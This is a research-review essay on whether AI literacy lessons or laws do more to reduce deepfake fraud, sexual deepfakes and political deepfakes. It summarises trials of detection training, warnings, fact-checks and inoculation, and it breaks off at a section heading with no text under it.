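# AI literacy education and direct regulation as ways to reduce deepfakes, fraud and other misuse of AI

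## The two approaches and how to compare them

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as a relative in trouble or a celebrity with an investment tip. Others humiliate people with sexual deepfakes, which show a real person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Governments, schools and companies have tried two broad remedies for these and other misuses of AI. One is AI literacy education, which teaches the knowledge and skills people need to recognise, use and judge AI systems and their output. The other is direct regulation, which puts legal duties or bans on people and firms.

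Which approach reduces misuse more seems to depend on whether the harm requires deceiving the victim, and on who is taught or regulated, though the evidence may yet overturn this answer. Fraud fails when the target sees through it, so teaching potential targets could help. But a fake nude photograph can hurt the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. No known study compares the two approaches on the same harm. Any comparison has to draw on separate studies with different people, countries and measures, so a small gap between two results may mean nothing.

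### Kinds of teaching and kinds of rule

The most familiar kind of AI literacy education is for possible victims. On 18 October, INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, launched a campaign of three short AI-generated videos that show the public how scammers use deepfakes. Lessons for possible offenders try to persuade people, often teenagers, not to make or share sexual deepfakes, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether they can tell a fake from a photograph. Developers and the staff of firms that use AI may also get training, in the hope that they will build fewer tools that are easy to misuse and notice misuse sooner. The European Union included a literacy duty of this kind in its AI Act, so education and regulation sometimes overlap.

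Rules differ in what they bind:

- A rule on the technology applies to an AI system or whoever supplies it. Bans on nudify tools, the apps and websites that turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual deepfake, belong here.
- A rule on content requires a label or watermark on AI-made material. Mitchell (2024), in *The Imperative of Collective Action Against the Threat of Deepfakes*, gave China's watermark requirement as an example, and warned that where only some false items carry a tag, people may take the untagged ones for authentic.
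- A rule on an intermediary applies to a platform, bank or other firm through which misuse passes. Britain, for instance, makes banks repay many victims of fraud.
- A rule on offenders punishes the person who misuses the tool. South Korea has gone further than most: according to *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence there, the law now forbids people to own, buy or view sexual deepfakes as well as to make them.

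One statute can combine several forms of regulation. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes the US Take It Down Act as combining criminal penalties for publishing intimate images without consent with a duty on platforms to remove them.

Much of what politicians and newspapers call AI regulation falls on intermediaries such as banks and platforms, and some of it has little to do with AI. The British repayment rule applies whether or not the caller used a cloned voice, and the removal duties in the American Act cover real photographs too. Lawmakers target intermediaries because offenders hide behind anonymous accounts or live abroad, while banks and large platforms have offices, licences and money to lose. Some intermediaries are still out of reach. *My body is not your Porn* describes how South Korean police could not get account data because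 the messaging service Telegram did not cooperate, and links such limits of case-by-case enforcement to the growing interest in rules for platforms and infrastructure. If a duty on banks cuts fraud, that is good evidence for such duties but rather weak evidence for imposing duties on the companies that build AI models.

### A simple model of harm

A rough piece of arithmetic helps to keep the measures apart:

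harm = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters make 100,000 attempts in a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim £500. That gives 2,000 victims and a loss of £1,000,000. Now suppose a lesson cuts the success rate from 2% to 1.8%, a fall of 0.2 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. (Research reports use both measures, and the second sounds much bigger.) The loss falls to £900,000. If AI then lets the fraudsters double their attempts, the loss rises to £1,800,000.

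The lesson still works in that last step. Without it the loss would be £2,000,000, so it now saves £200,000 a year, up from £100,000. But anyone who compares the two years sees losses double, from £900,000 to £1,800,000, and could easily conclude that the lesson failed. The example also assumes that every target took the lesson. If only a third did, it would save about £33,000 in the first year.

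AI can increase both the number of scam attempts and the share that succeed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), a yearly account of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with prospective investors, which raises the number of attempts. It also describes callers who clone the voice of a loved one in distress, which presumably raises the share that succeed.

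AI literacy education and direct regulation act on different factors, and both leave room for what researchers call displacement, in which misuse shifts to another tool, site, channel or country after one closes.

| Measure | Factor it mainly acts on | Where misuse can move |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching possible victims | Share that succeed | To people who had no lesson, or to a trick the lesson left out |
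| Teaching possible offenders | Attempts | Little displacement if the person gives up the idea |
| Teaching developers and staff | Attempts, through safer tools; share that succeed, through alert staff | To tools from less careful developers, or to firms with untrained staff |
| Rule on the technology | Attempts | To another tool or a supplier abroad |
| Rule on content | Share that succeed, where the harm needs deception | To tools and sites that add no label |
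| Rule on an intermediary | Any of the three: a platform can close accounts, a bank can stop a payment or freeze it afterwards | To another platform or means of payment |
| Rule on offenders | Attempts | To anonymous services and to offenders in other countries |

Displacement can cancel most of a gain. In the invented fraud example, before the lesson, a ban might close a tool behind 40,000 of the 100,000 attempts. If nobody switches tools, harm falls to £600,000. If 30,000 of those attempts move to a rival tool, harm falls only to £900,000, the same result as the modest lesson. Researchers who measured only the closed tool's use would see it fall to zero and miss the displacement.

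The last factor, loss per success, needs some care, because victims can get money back either by recovering what was stolen or by being compensated. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases that involved $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and got $679 million frozen. When frozen money goes back to its owner, the thief loses it and the harm shrinks. If a bank instead repays a customer's £500 out of its own funds, the thief keeps the £500 and the loss moves from the customer to the bank. Compensation may be fair, and for a household without savings it may matter more than anything else, but it reduces total losses only if the cost pushes the bank to stop more fraudulent payments before they leave.

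### Harm by deception and harm without it

The model fits fraud well because fraud works only if it deceives someone. Most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs without deception, even if everyone knows the material is fake.

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) tested something close to this distinction by asking adults to judge deepfake videos, some of which were labelled as fictional. The label made participants think videos without sexual content were much less wrongful, but it made no difference for sexual ones. In a follow-up, people judged making and spreading a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as spreading a real intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. These are onlookers' opinions about wrongdoing and don't measure what the person in the video suffers, but they fit other accounts of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out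 that damage to reputation and relationships may persist after an image is proved fake, because people often keep their first emotional response to it. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) places one harm earlier, a violation of sexual privacy that occurs when someone makes the image for their own gratification, before anyone else has seen it.

The model's middle factor, whether an attempt succeeds, means something different for sexual deepfakes than for fraud. Fraud succeeds when the target believes it, but a sexual deepfake succeeds once the tool produces a picture, whether or not viewers believe it. Teaching viewers to spot fakes therefore cannot prevent this harm. At best, it reduces the damage that comes from people who would otherwise have thought the picture genuine. Lessons for possible offenders could still reduce attempts, and teaching victims how to get a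 picture removed may limit how far it spreads.

Some misuse depends only partly on deception. When a blackmailer threatens to send a fake nude to someone's family, the victim knows the image is fake. The threat works because the family might believe it, or because the image would be humiliating either way. If the family were better at detecting fakes, the threat would be weaker but would not disappear.

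### How large the problem is

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints linked to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These were a small part of the year's totals, which HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives as 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses.

The AI figure is imprecise because a complaint counts as "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence, even if nobody has shown that the criminal used it. A victim of a bogus "AI trading" fund could count even if people wrote every message by hand, while someone who never suspected that the voice on the phone was a clone would not. The FBI thinks this second error is common. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the bureau takes the difference to show that many victims do not realise how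 far AI was involved. That may be right, but the difference would look the same if most investment scammers did not need AI, and complaint data cannot show which explanation is correct. The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is also no trend to examine.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, gives a partial check. It estimated that individuals lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Victims said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. The 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost, so multiplying the two figures would not give the cost of AI-enabled fraud. Gallup also warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. The survey's funders included banks, telecoms firms and Meta.

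Financial loss is a poor measure of harm that doesn't involve deception. In the FBI data, the 2,527 AI-related complaints about extortion, harassment or stalking involved losses of only $4.4 million. For sexual deepfakes, a count of victims is more useful. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, scaled up with population data. In the worst-affected countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of that size. Children can report only the images they know about, so the true number could well be higher.

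### What studies measure, and how

If official totals are this uncertain, a rise or fall in them is weak evidence about any one measure, and the comparison has to rely on studies of particular lessons and rules. These studies measure different outcomes. Knowledge is the weakest evidence, because a pupil who can define "deepfake" in a quiz may still forward one. Performance in a test, such as sorting real faces from fake ones, shows a skill, but people taking the test know to expect fakes. Behaviour at work or at home is better evidence, for example whether an employee clicks on a link in an unexpected email on a busy day. Recorded losses, or for sexual deepfakes the number of victims and images, come closest to measuring the harm itself. When researchers measure any of these outcomes also matters, because an effect they find the same afternoon may have gone a month later.

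Even recorded losses can be misleading, because they depend on victims reporting them. Gallup found that victims had reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, or to federal law enforcement, and that 65% of adults did not think they would know where to report a $5,000 loss. A campaign that taught people where to report scams could raise the official total even as actual losses fell.

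The other issue is whether the measure caused the change. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive a lesson or not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the lesson. The doubling of attempts in the invented example would affect both groups equally, so it would not distort the result. But displacement can distort it. If fraudsters switch from the trained group to the untrained one, the gap between the groups widens and the lesson looks more effective than it is.

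Legislators rarely assign laws at random, so researchers who study regulation mostly have to rely on quasi-experiments, which use an event or cut-off outside their control to imitate random assignment. For example, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* examines how the Take It Down Act and the closure of a large sexual deepfake website affected the volume of sexual deepfakes on three other sites. It uses the volume of other content on those sites to estimate how many sexual deepfakes would have appeared without either event, and compares that estimate with the actual number. If the Act or the closure also changed how much other content people posted, the comparison would be biased, and a larger sample would not correct it.

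## Teaching people to spot deepfake images

Many randomised trials of AI literacy education teach only how to tell fake pictures from real ones. This skill matters mainly for fraud and other harms that rely on deception.

### Five short lessons

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 adults in the United States. They assigned each person by chance to a control group, which had no lesson, or to one of five short lessons:

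- Text: five written hints about common errors. Look for misshapen hands, for skin that seems too perfect, for objects that could not work and lettering that makes no sense, for shadows and reflections that break the laws of physics, and for scenes that are culturally or historically unlikely.
- Text with pictures: the same hints, each beside a fake image that shows the error.
- Game: the same hints and pictures, with points for clicking on the error within 30 seconds.
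- Practice with feedback: ten images, five of them real, with an immediate verdict on each answer but no hints.
- Explanation: a paragraph on how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

Everyone then judged 15 images, ten fake and five real, and said whether they would share each one on social media. Two weeks later they judged another 15. Half the participants saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a harder second set would not be mistaken for forgetting. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, gave the same answer to every image or took an unusual amount of time, which left 1,112 participants in the analysis.

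| Lesson | Fakes spotted, same day | Fakes spotted, two weeks later | Real images recognised, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 61.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% |
| Text | 68.8% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| Text with pictures | 74.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Game | 65.7% | 61.5% | 81.4% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% | 84.3% |
| Explanation | 64.5% | 64.0% | 84.0% |

On the day of the lesson, only the text and picture lessons raised accuracy on fakes by more than chance could readily explain. The picture lesson raised it most, by 13 percentage points. The picture group mistook fakes for real images 25.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the control group. That is a relative fall of about a third, a large effect for such a short lesson.

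The explanation of how generators work made no significant difference. Knowing that a generator learns from millions of photographs does not tell anyone where to look for its mistakes, so a course that only explains the technology may leave people no better at spotting what it produces. Ten rounds of practice did not help either. Geissler and colleagues suspect that ten were too few, though they also cite an earlier experiment in which people practised on 128 faces and still did little better than guessing. Feeling sure of one's answers was a poor guide to being right. The practice group reported the highest confidence of all, 74 out of 100 against 68 in the control group, and spotted the fewest fakes. (The difference in confidence could be chance.)

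The text lesson helped less with fakes that had already reached many people. It raised accuracy by only about 5 points on the half that had gone viral, compared with about 11 points on those that had never spread widely. People were already better at spotting the viral fakes without any lesson, which left less room for improvement.

### How long the gain lasts

At two weeks, no lesson group differed significantly from the control group, though the picture group was still 4.9 points ahead. The trial could easily have missed a lasting gain of that size, because even its full sample could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 7 points or more, and about a third of the participants had dropped out by then. A separate analysis that followed the same people over time did find that the picture group's advantage had shrunk significantly, by about 7 points.

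Geissler and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 600 new participants and analysed data from 561 of them. Unlike the main study, they preregistered this one, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that they could not choose whichever analysis gave the best result. The text, picture and game lessons all raised same-day accuracy on fakes, from 68.5% in the control group to 79.8%, 81.1% and 77.7% respectively. Two weeks later, the picture group was still significantly ahead of the control group, at 77.5% against 68.9%. Together, the two experiments suggest that the benefit of the picture lesson shrinks within two weeks but probably doesn't vanish, though neither followed participants for longer.

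The results on sharing are less encouraging. In the main study, people in the control group were willing to share 14.7% of the fakes they had correctly recognised, and the picture lesson cut this to 6.3%. The game and the explanation also reduced it. These effects had disappeared two weeks later, and the validation study found no such reduction. In that study, after two weeks, people who had read the explanation were willing to share 11.7% of the fakes they recognised, compared with 2.7% in the control group. Both studies relied on survey answers and did not check what participants posted. Some people are evidently willing to share a picture they know to be fake, and a political fake may influence even viewers who know it is fake.

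Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, compared tips on identifying deepfakes, a warning alone, and both together in an online experiment with US residents. The tips improved detection. This fits the results of Geissler and colleagues, since people who are only warned know to be suspicious but not what to look for. Huang and Hu also varied the format, and video most increased people's sense that they understood AI, though that doesn't mean they spotted more fakes. Accuracy was still high in all the groups a week later, which suggests that people hadn't forgotten much. But if those who had seen only a warning also scored well, there is little reason to credit the tips for the later result.

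Tips may also need to be specific to AI. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* describes a preregistered experiment in which advice on spotting AI-made images did more than general advice on misinformation to help people tell true headlines from false ones. However, Geissler and colleagues point out that people in that experiment also became worse at recognising real images.

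### Doubt about real images

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their own lessons preserved trust in real images, but their evidence does not firmly establish this. The control group recognised 84.0% of the real images and the picture group 80.0%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the lessons may still have reduced recognition by an amount that the study was too small to detect.

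To tell these apart, the researchers used an equivalence test. They chose to treat any difference of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible, then calculated a confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, the test supports the claim that the lesson made no meaningful difference. For the picture lesson, the interval ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2, so the test was inconclusive, which is not evidence of no effect. The tests of the other four lessons were also inconclusive. The interval was wide partly because each person saw only five real images, so a single mistake lowered their score on those images by 20 points.

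The paper's other checks gave conflicting results. When the researchers put back answers about images that people had seen before or that had failed to load, the picture group's loss of accuracy on real images became significant. But this result is weak evidence, because the check restored only 2–3% of the answers, too few to explain why the interval narrowed by almost a third. In the validation study, accuracy on real images was almost the same in the control group (83.3%) and the picture group (83.1%). The game did worse in that study, lowering accuracy on real images to 74.8%.

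A loss of 4 points sounds minor next to a gain of 13. Whether it is minor depends on the base rate, the share of images that are fake to begin with. In the experiment two thirds of the images were fake. Suppose instead that someone scrolls past 1,000 images of which 50 are fake, and that the averages from the main study hold:

| | No lesson | Picture lesson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes spotted, out of 50 | 31 | 37 | about 6 more |
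| Real images doubted, out of 950 | 152 | 190 | about 38 more |

After the lesson, the person catches about 6 more fakes but also doubts about 38 more real pictures. Overall accuracy falls from about 83% to 80%, although the same lesson raised it from 69% to 76% in the experiment. On these averages, the lesson reduces total mistakes only if more than about 23% of the pictures people see are fake.

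The increase in fakes caught is fairly solid, but the figure of 38 more real images doubted is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 12 fewer to 88 more. With the validation study's averages, people who took the lesson would catch about 6 more fakes and doubt only 2 more real images. The 5% share of fakes is also invented. People who expect fakes in a test are probably more suspicious than people looking at holiday photographs, so both columns may overstate how often people doubt images in everyday life.

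Whether it is worse to believe a fake image or dismiss a real one depends on the situation. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe how an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, led Network Rail to halt trains in December 2025, delaying 32 services. If its staff had dismissed a genuine photograph of such damage, the result could have been far worse than a delay. But someone about to send savings to a stranger loses little by doubting a few honest advertisements.

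Other trials have found the same side effect. According to Kamali and colleagues, training in one earlier study of AI-made faces raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Their own trial suggests that this side effect is avoidable. They gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The real images had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on real images and by 4 on fakes, though the gain on fakes could be chance. With so few participants, the estimates are imprecise (the gain on real images could be anything from 1 to 28 points), and the researchers did not retest anyone later.

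The wording of a warning might also help. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer designed messages that put the threat of misinformation in proportion to the amount of accurate information, in effect giving people the base rate. They compared these messages with traditional warnings in an experiment with 1,105 people in the United States.

### Cues that go out of date

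Hints about hands, lettering and shadows describe the mistakes of particular generators. Geissler and colleagues collected their fakes in 2024, and some of the viral images date from 2023. When a developer fixes a mistake, the hint about it stops helping. It may even do harm if people take a normal hand as proof that a picture is real.

For *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues inspected 100 portraits from each of five image generators. With StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, the left and right earrings did not match in more than half of the portraits that showed earrings. In portraits made with OpenAI's image generator through GPT-5 in 2025, the inspectors found no faulty teeth, eyes, ears, earrings, glasses or clothing, and no unnatural lighting. The most common remaining sign was an overall look that was too perfect, which appeared in more than half of these portraits.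 Some also had hair that was too smooth or a background that was too plain.

The newer portraits were easier to spot than the older ones. Before any lesson, people who judged single images got 75–82% right when the fakes came from GPT-5, but only 56–58% when they came from StyleGAN2. Untrained people apparently notice GPT-5's glossy style more readily than a flaw such as a mismatched earring. This may not last, because a developer could tone the style down and a user might avoid it by asking for a dull snapshot. The fakes in the study were also unretouched, whereas a fraudster can make many versions and pick the most convincing.

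Guo and colleagues then tested two kinds of lesson on 524 people. A general lesson covered all five generators, while a specific lesson covered only the generator whose images the person would judge.

| Fakes from | Lesson | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | General | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| StyleGAN2 | Specific | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | General | 88.0% | 81.2% |
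| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | Specific | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | General | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 | Specific | 82.0% | 93.9% |

These figures cover fake and real images together, shown one at a time. The general lesson improved accuracy for the oldest generator, had no measurable effect for GPT-5 and reduced accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also lowered accuracy on real images for three of the five generators, which the specific lesson did not. But people who see a suspicious picture online rarely know which generator made it, so the general lesson is closer to what a school or public campaign could offer.

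Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again, and Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy. That interval is much longer than the fortnight in the trial by Geissler and colleagues, and the result counts against the view that such lessons always fade quickly. But every participant had taken one of the two lessons, and without an untrained group, nobody can tell how much of the later accuracy came from the lesson and how much from five more months of seeing AI images. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) raises the possibility that people may also pick up new cues through exposure as generators become more realistic.

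### Are people at chance?

People detect some AI-generated material no better than chance, as reports on deepfakes often state, but they do much better on other material. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study in which people often performed at or below chance on images, audio and text. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people were about 85% accurate on both real and AI-made portraits, with 80.4% for images from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% for images from Google's Imagen 3. A single figure for human accuracy therefore means little without the generator, the kind of picture and the date.

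Recent deepfake videos are harder to spot. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on five-second silent clips of a single person speaking. The fakes were made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The volunteers caught 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other collections, where many of the fakes only swap a face or animate a mouth. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips as real.

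Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% detection rate for fake clips barely above chance, but this slightly understates how well the volunteers did. They labelled only 24% of the real clips as fake, so if they had been unable to see any difference, they would have labelled about 24% of the fakes that way too. On average they could tell the two apart, though not well. They could not do so when LTX 2.3 generated a clip from the first frame of a real video. They caught 25.2% of those clips, almost the same as the share of real clips they labelled fake, which suggests there are very few visual cues to teach in such cases. Detection rates for the other generators ranged from 33.6% for Wan 2.2, when it also started from a real first frame, to 76.5% for Grok Imagine 1.0.

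Teaching also has a weaker record with video. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) gave some of 1,361 people in Switzerland a brief lesson before they judged ten-second clips. The lesson had no direct effect on detection, but its effect varied with people's media literacy and earlier experience of deepfakes.

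Cloned voices may be the hardest fakes to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. It adds that fakes which combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than sound or text alone, so people might do somewhat better on DF26's silent clips if the clips had sound. Hints about hands and shadows are useless on a phone call because there is no picture. None of the trials described here taught people to recognise a cloned voice or tested a lesson on material from a generator released in 2026.

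### Repeating lessons, or checking sources

The simplest reply from defenders of teaching is to repeat the lessons and keep them up to date. Short texts and pictures cost little, and a school can replace last year's examples. Repetition makes sense because people forget what they learn, as they also do with lessons against fraud, but it could make them doubt real images more. Geissler and colleagues note that in one study of AI-made faces, repeated lessons on visual errors made people more likely to call any face fake, possibly because the lessons contained no real faces. A repeated lesson should probably include plenty of real pictures, as the analysts' lesson tried to do by including seven. Updating the examples helps only if the newest fakes still contain errors that people can see.

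Geissler and colleagues argue that many deceivers don't need perfect fakes and will keep using cheaper, weaker tools, whose fakes people can still spot with visual hints. That was a reasonable expectation for the images of 2024, but it looks less reasonable now. Volunteers in DF26 could not tell clips made by LTX 2.3 from real ones, and that generator is free to download and took about three minutes to make a clip on a single high-end chip.

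Teaching people to check a picture's source is more promising than teaching them to inspect its pixels. They can check who posted it, whether a reliable outlet has it too, and where it appeared before. These habits don't go out of date when generators improve, but the evidence for them is mixed. Kamali and colleagues describe an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgement by 26.5% at first, but the effect did not last. They also cite research in which people who searched online to check a false story sometimes came to believe it more. Looking up each suspicious picture also takes time, and a search may find nothing if the fake is new.

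People might be better at checking images together than alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where users try to work out together whether an image or video is real, and points out that most experiments test people alone, with a fixed set of images. Someone who gets a phone call that seems to be from a relative in trouble can make a simpler check by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number. That way they don't have to judge the voice, provided they remember to do it while frightened.

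## Political deepfakes: warnings, media literacy and labelling laws

Lessons in spotting fakes and laws that require labels on AI-made material both rely on people disregarding a video once they know it is fake. Political deepfakes are a good test of whether people do this, because a video of a politician confessing to a crime might damage the politician even among viewers who know the confession never happened.

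### What a warning changes

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. They made their own videos, so nobody could have seen them before. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of an invented local official in a bar, admitting he took a bribe. For the fake version, the researchers used face-swapping software to put another man's face on the actor. In the third, people in Britain watched an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating a burger.

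Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The first two experiments also had a control group, who saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 for "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

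| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the person guilty because of the fake video, no warning | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| The same, after the specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Found the person guilty because of the video, control group | 12.0% | 10.4% | no control group |
| Thought the video was fake, after the specific warning | 69% | 82% | 60% |
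| Share of warned believers who still found the person guilty because of the video | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |

(In the last row, the figure for the second experiment also includes people who read the generic warning and thought the video was fake.)

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about three fifths of the video's effect on guilt ratings. The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. But about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still found the person guilty because of it.

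Some of the viewers counted as accepting the warning may only have leaned towards thinking the video was fake, because Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together. Most of those who accepted the warning also pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. As generators improve, viewers will find fewer defects that confirm a warning, and may believe it less often.

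A more serious doubt is that the setting was fictional. Some participants may have judged John Carter as they would the villain in a crime film, who is guilty within the story even though the story is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out, although the written explanations gave no sign of it. The groups were also small. Only 34 people saw the fake video after the specific warning in the second experiment, so the true figure behind that 47.1% could plausibly be from about 30% to 64%.

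A larger follow-up makes chance an unlikely explanation. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused an invented politician of a hit-and-run. The warning lowered ratings of his guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had only read about the crash did. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that viewers who reject the accusation no longer know who was driving, and may fall back on the only answer they have heard. The case was still fictional, so it remains uncertain whether the result applies to real ones.

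The generic warning made people no more likely to think the fake video was fake, but it lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73 for that video and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the genuine one. As with some lessons on spotting fake images, people became more doubtful without becoming better at telling real from fake, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for this reason. A specific warning can also make people doubt a genuine video if it is applied by mistake. When the researchers attached one to the genuine video, the share who found Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician caught in a real recording could benefit from such a mistake, or could claim that the recording is a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

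### Fact-checks and real politicians

Voters' existing opinions of real politicians might protect them from a fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports an experiment published by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues in *Communication Research*. In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some of the Americans saw a fake video in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some of the Dutch participants saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

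Viewers found the fakes far less believable than genuine videos, but their opinion of the politician still fell, most of all among the politician's own supporters. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made it even less believable to them but did not repair the politician's reputation. Others read a media literacy message beforehand, with tips on questioning sources and recognising fabricated news, which had almost no measurable effect. Most of the damage faded by the end of the week without any help, but damage from a fake released two days before a vote might not fade in time.

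Fact-checking worked much better in another experiment. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fake material that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos, whether made with AI or ordinary editing, worsened people's attitudes toward the politician and made them less inclined to vote for the politician, while text-only fakes did not. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

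The two experiments used different politicians, accusations and fact-checks, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Perhaps a fact-check is better at clearing someone of a specific act, such as taking money, than at removing the discomfort of having watched a familiar politician say something repellent. Neither result supports relying on general media literacy tips. However, the Pelosi and Buma fakes were easy to doubt, since the statements were very out of character and voice actors supplied the sound, so viewers who were already suspicious may have had little to learn from the tips.

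### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, is a more ambitious kind of lesson. By analogy with a vaccine, a teacher shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique and explains how it works, so that they resist it later. For example, a short video might show how words like "horrifying" grab attention, or how a speaker offers only two choices when there are more. Because the lesson covers a technique rather than a particular claim, it could in principle protect people against stories that nobody has invented yet.

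Some evidence is favourable. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes research in which inoculation gave full protection against misinformation about climate change a week later. Several experiments have also found that short videos help people recognise manipulation techniques, and a Google campaign using such videos reached 21 million Germans. But researchers in both the video experiments and the campaign usually asked people directly whether a post used the technique, whereas someone scrolling through a feed has to notice it unprompted.

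In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether a 90-second video about emotional manipulation changes what people like and share. In four randomised experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either that video or an unrelated one, and then kept scrolling. The researchers recorded what they liked and shared.

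| Posts in the feed | Effect of the inoculation video on sharing manipulative or emotional posts |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | None found |
| Invented posts using several manipulation techniques | None found |
| Invented posts testing emotional manipulation only | Small reduction (d = 0.16) |

The measure d expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores within a group. With a d of 0.16, the average person who saw the video would show more restraint than about 56% of those who did not. If the video had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

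Supporters of inoculation can fairly object to the test with real tweets, because emotional language is not always manipulative and a horrifying story may be true and worth sharing. The result for invented posts with several techniques is harder to dismiss, because those posts did contain emotional manipulation and the video still made no difference to how often people shared them.

Games have a mixed record too. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study, tested Indian players of Bad News, an inoculation game, and found them no better at telling true headlines from false ones afterwards. It also cites a re-analysis of earlier studies in which players mostly became more likely to call any headline false. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious concerns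 about the only meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) they know of that covers all inoculation against misinformation. Its average is therefore a shaky basis for settling such disagreements or making policy. All this research used text or headlines, and inoculation against deepfake videos could work better or worse.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

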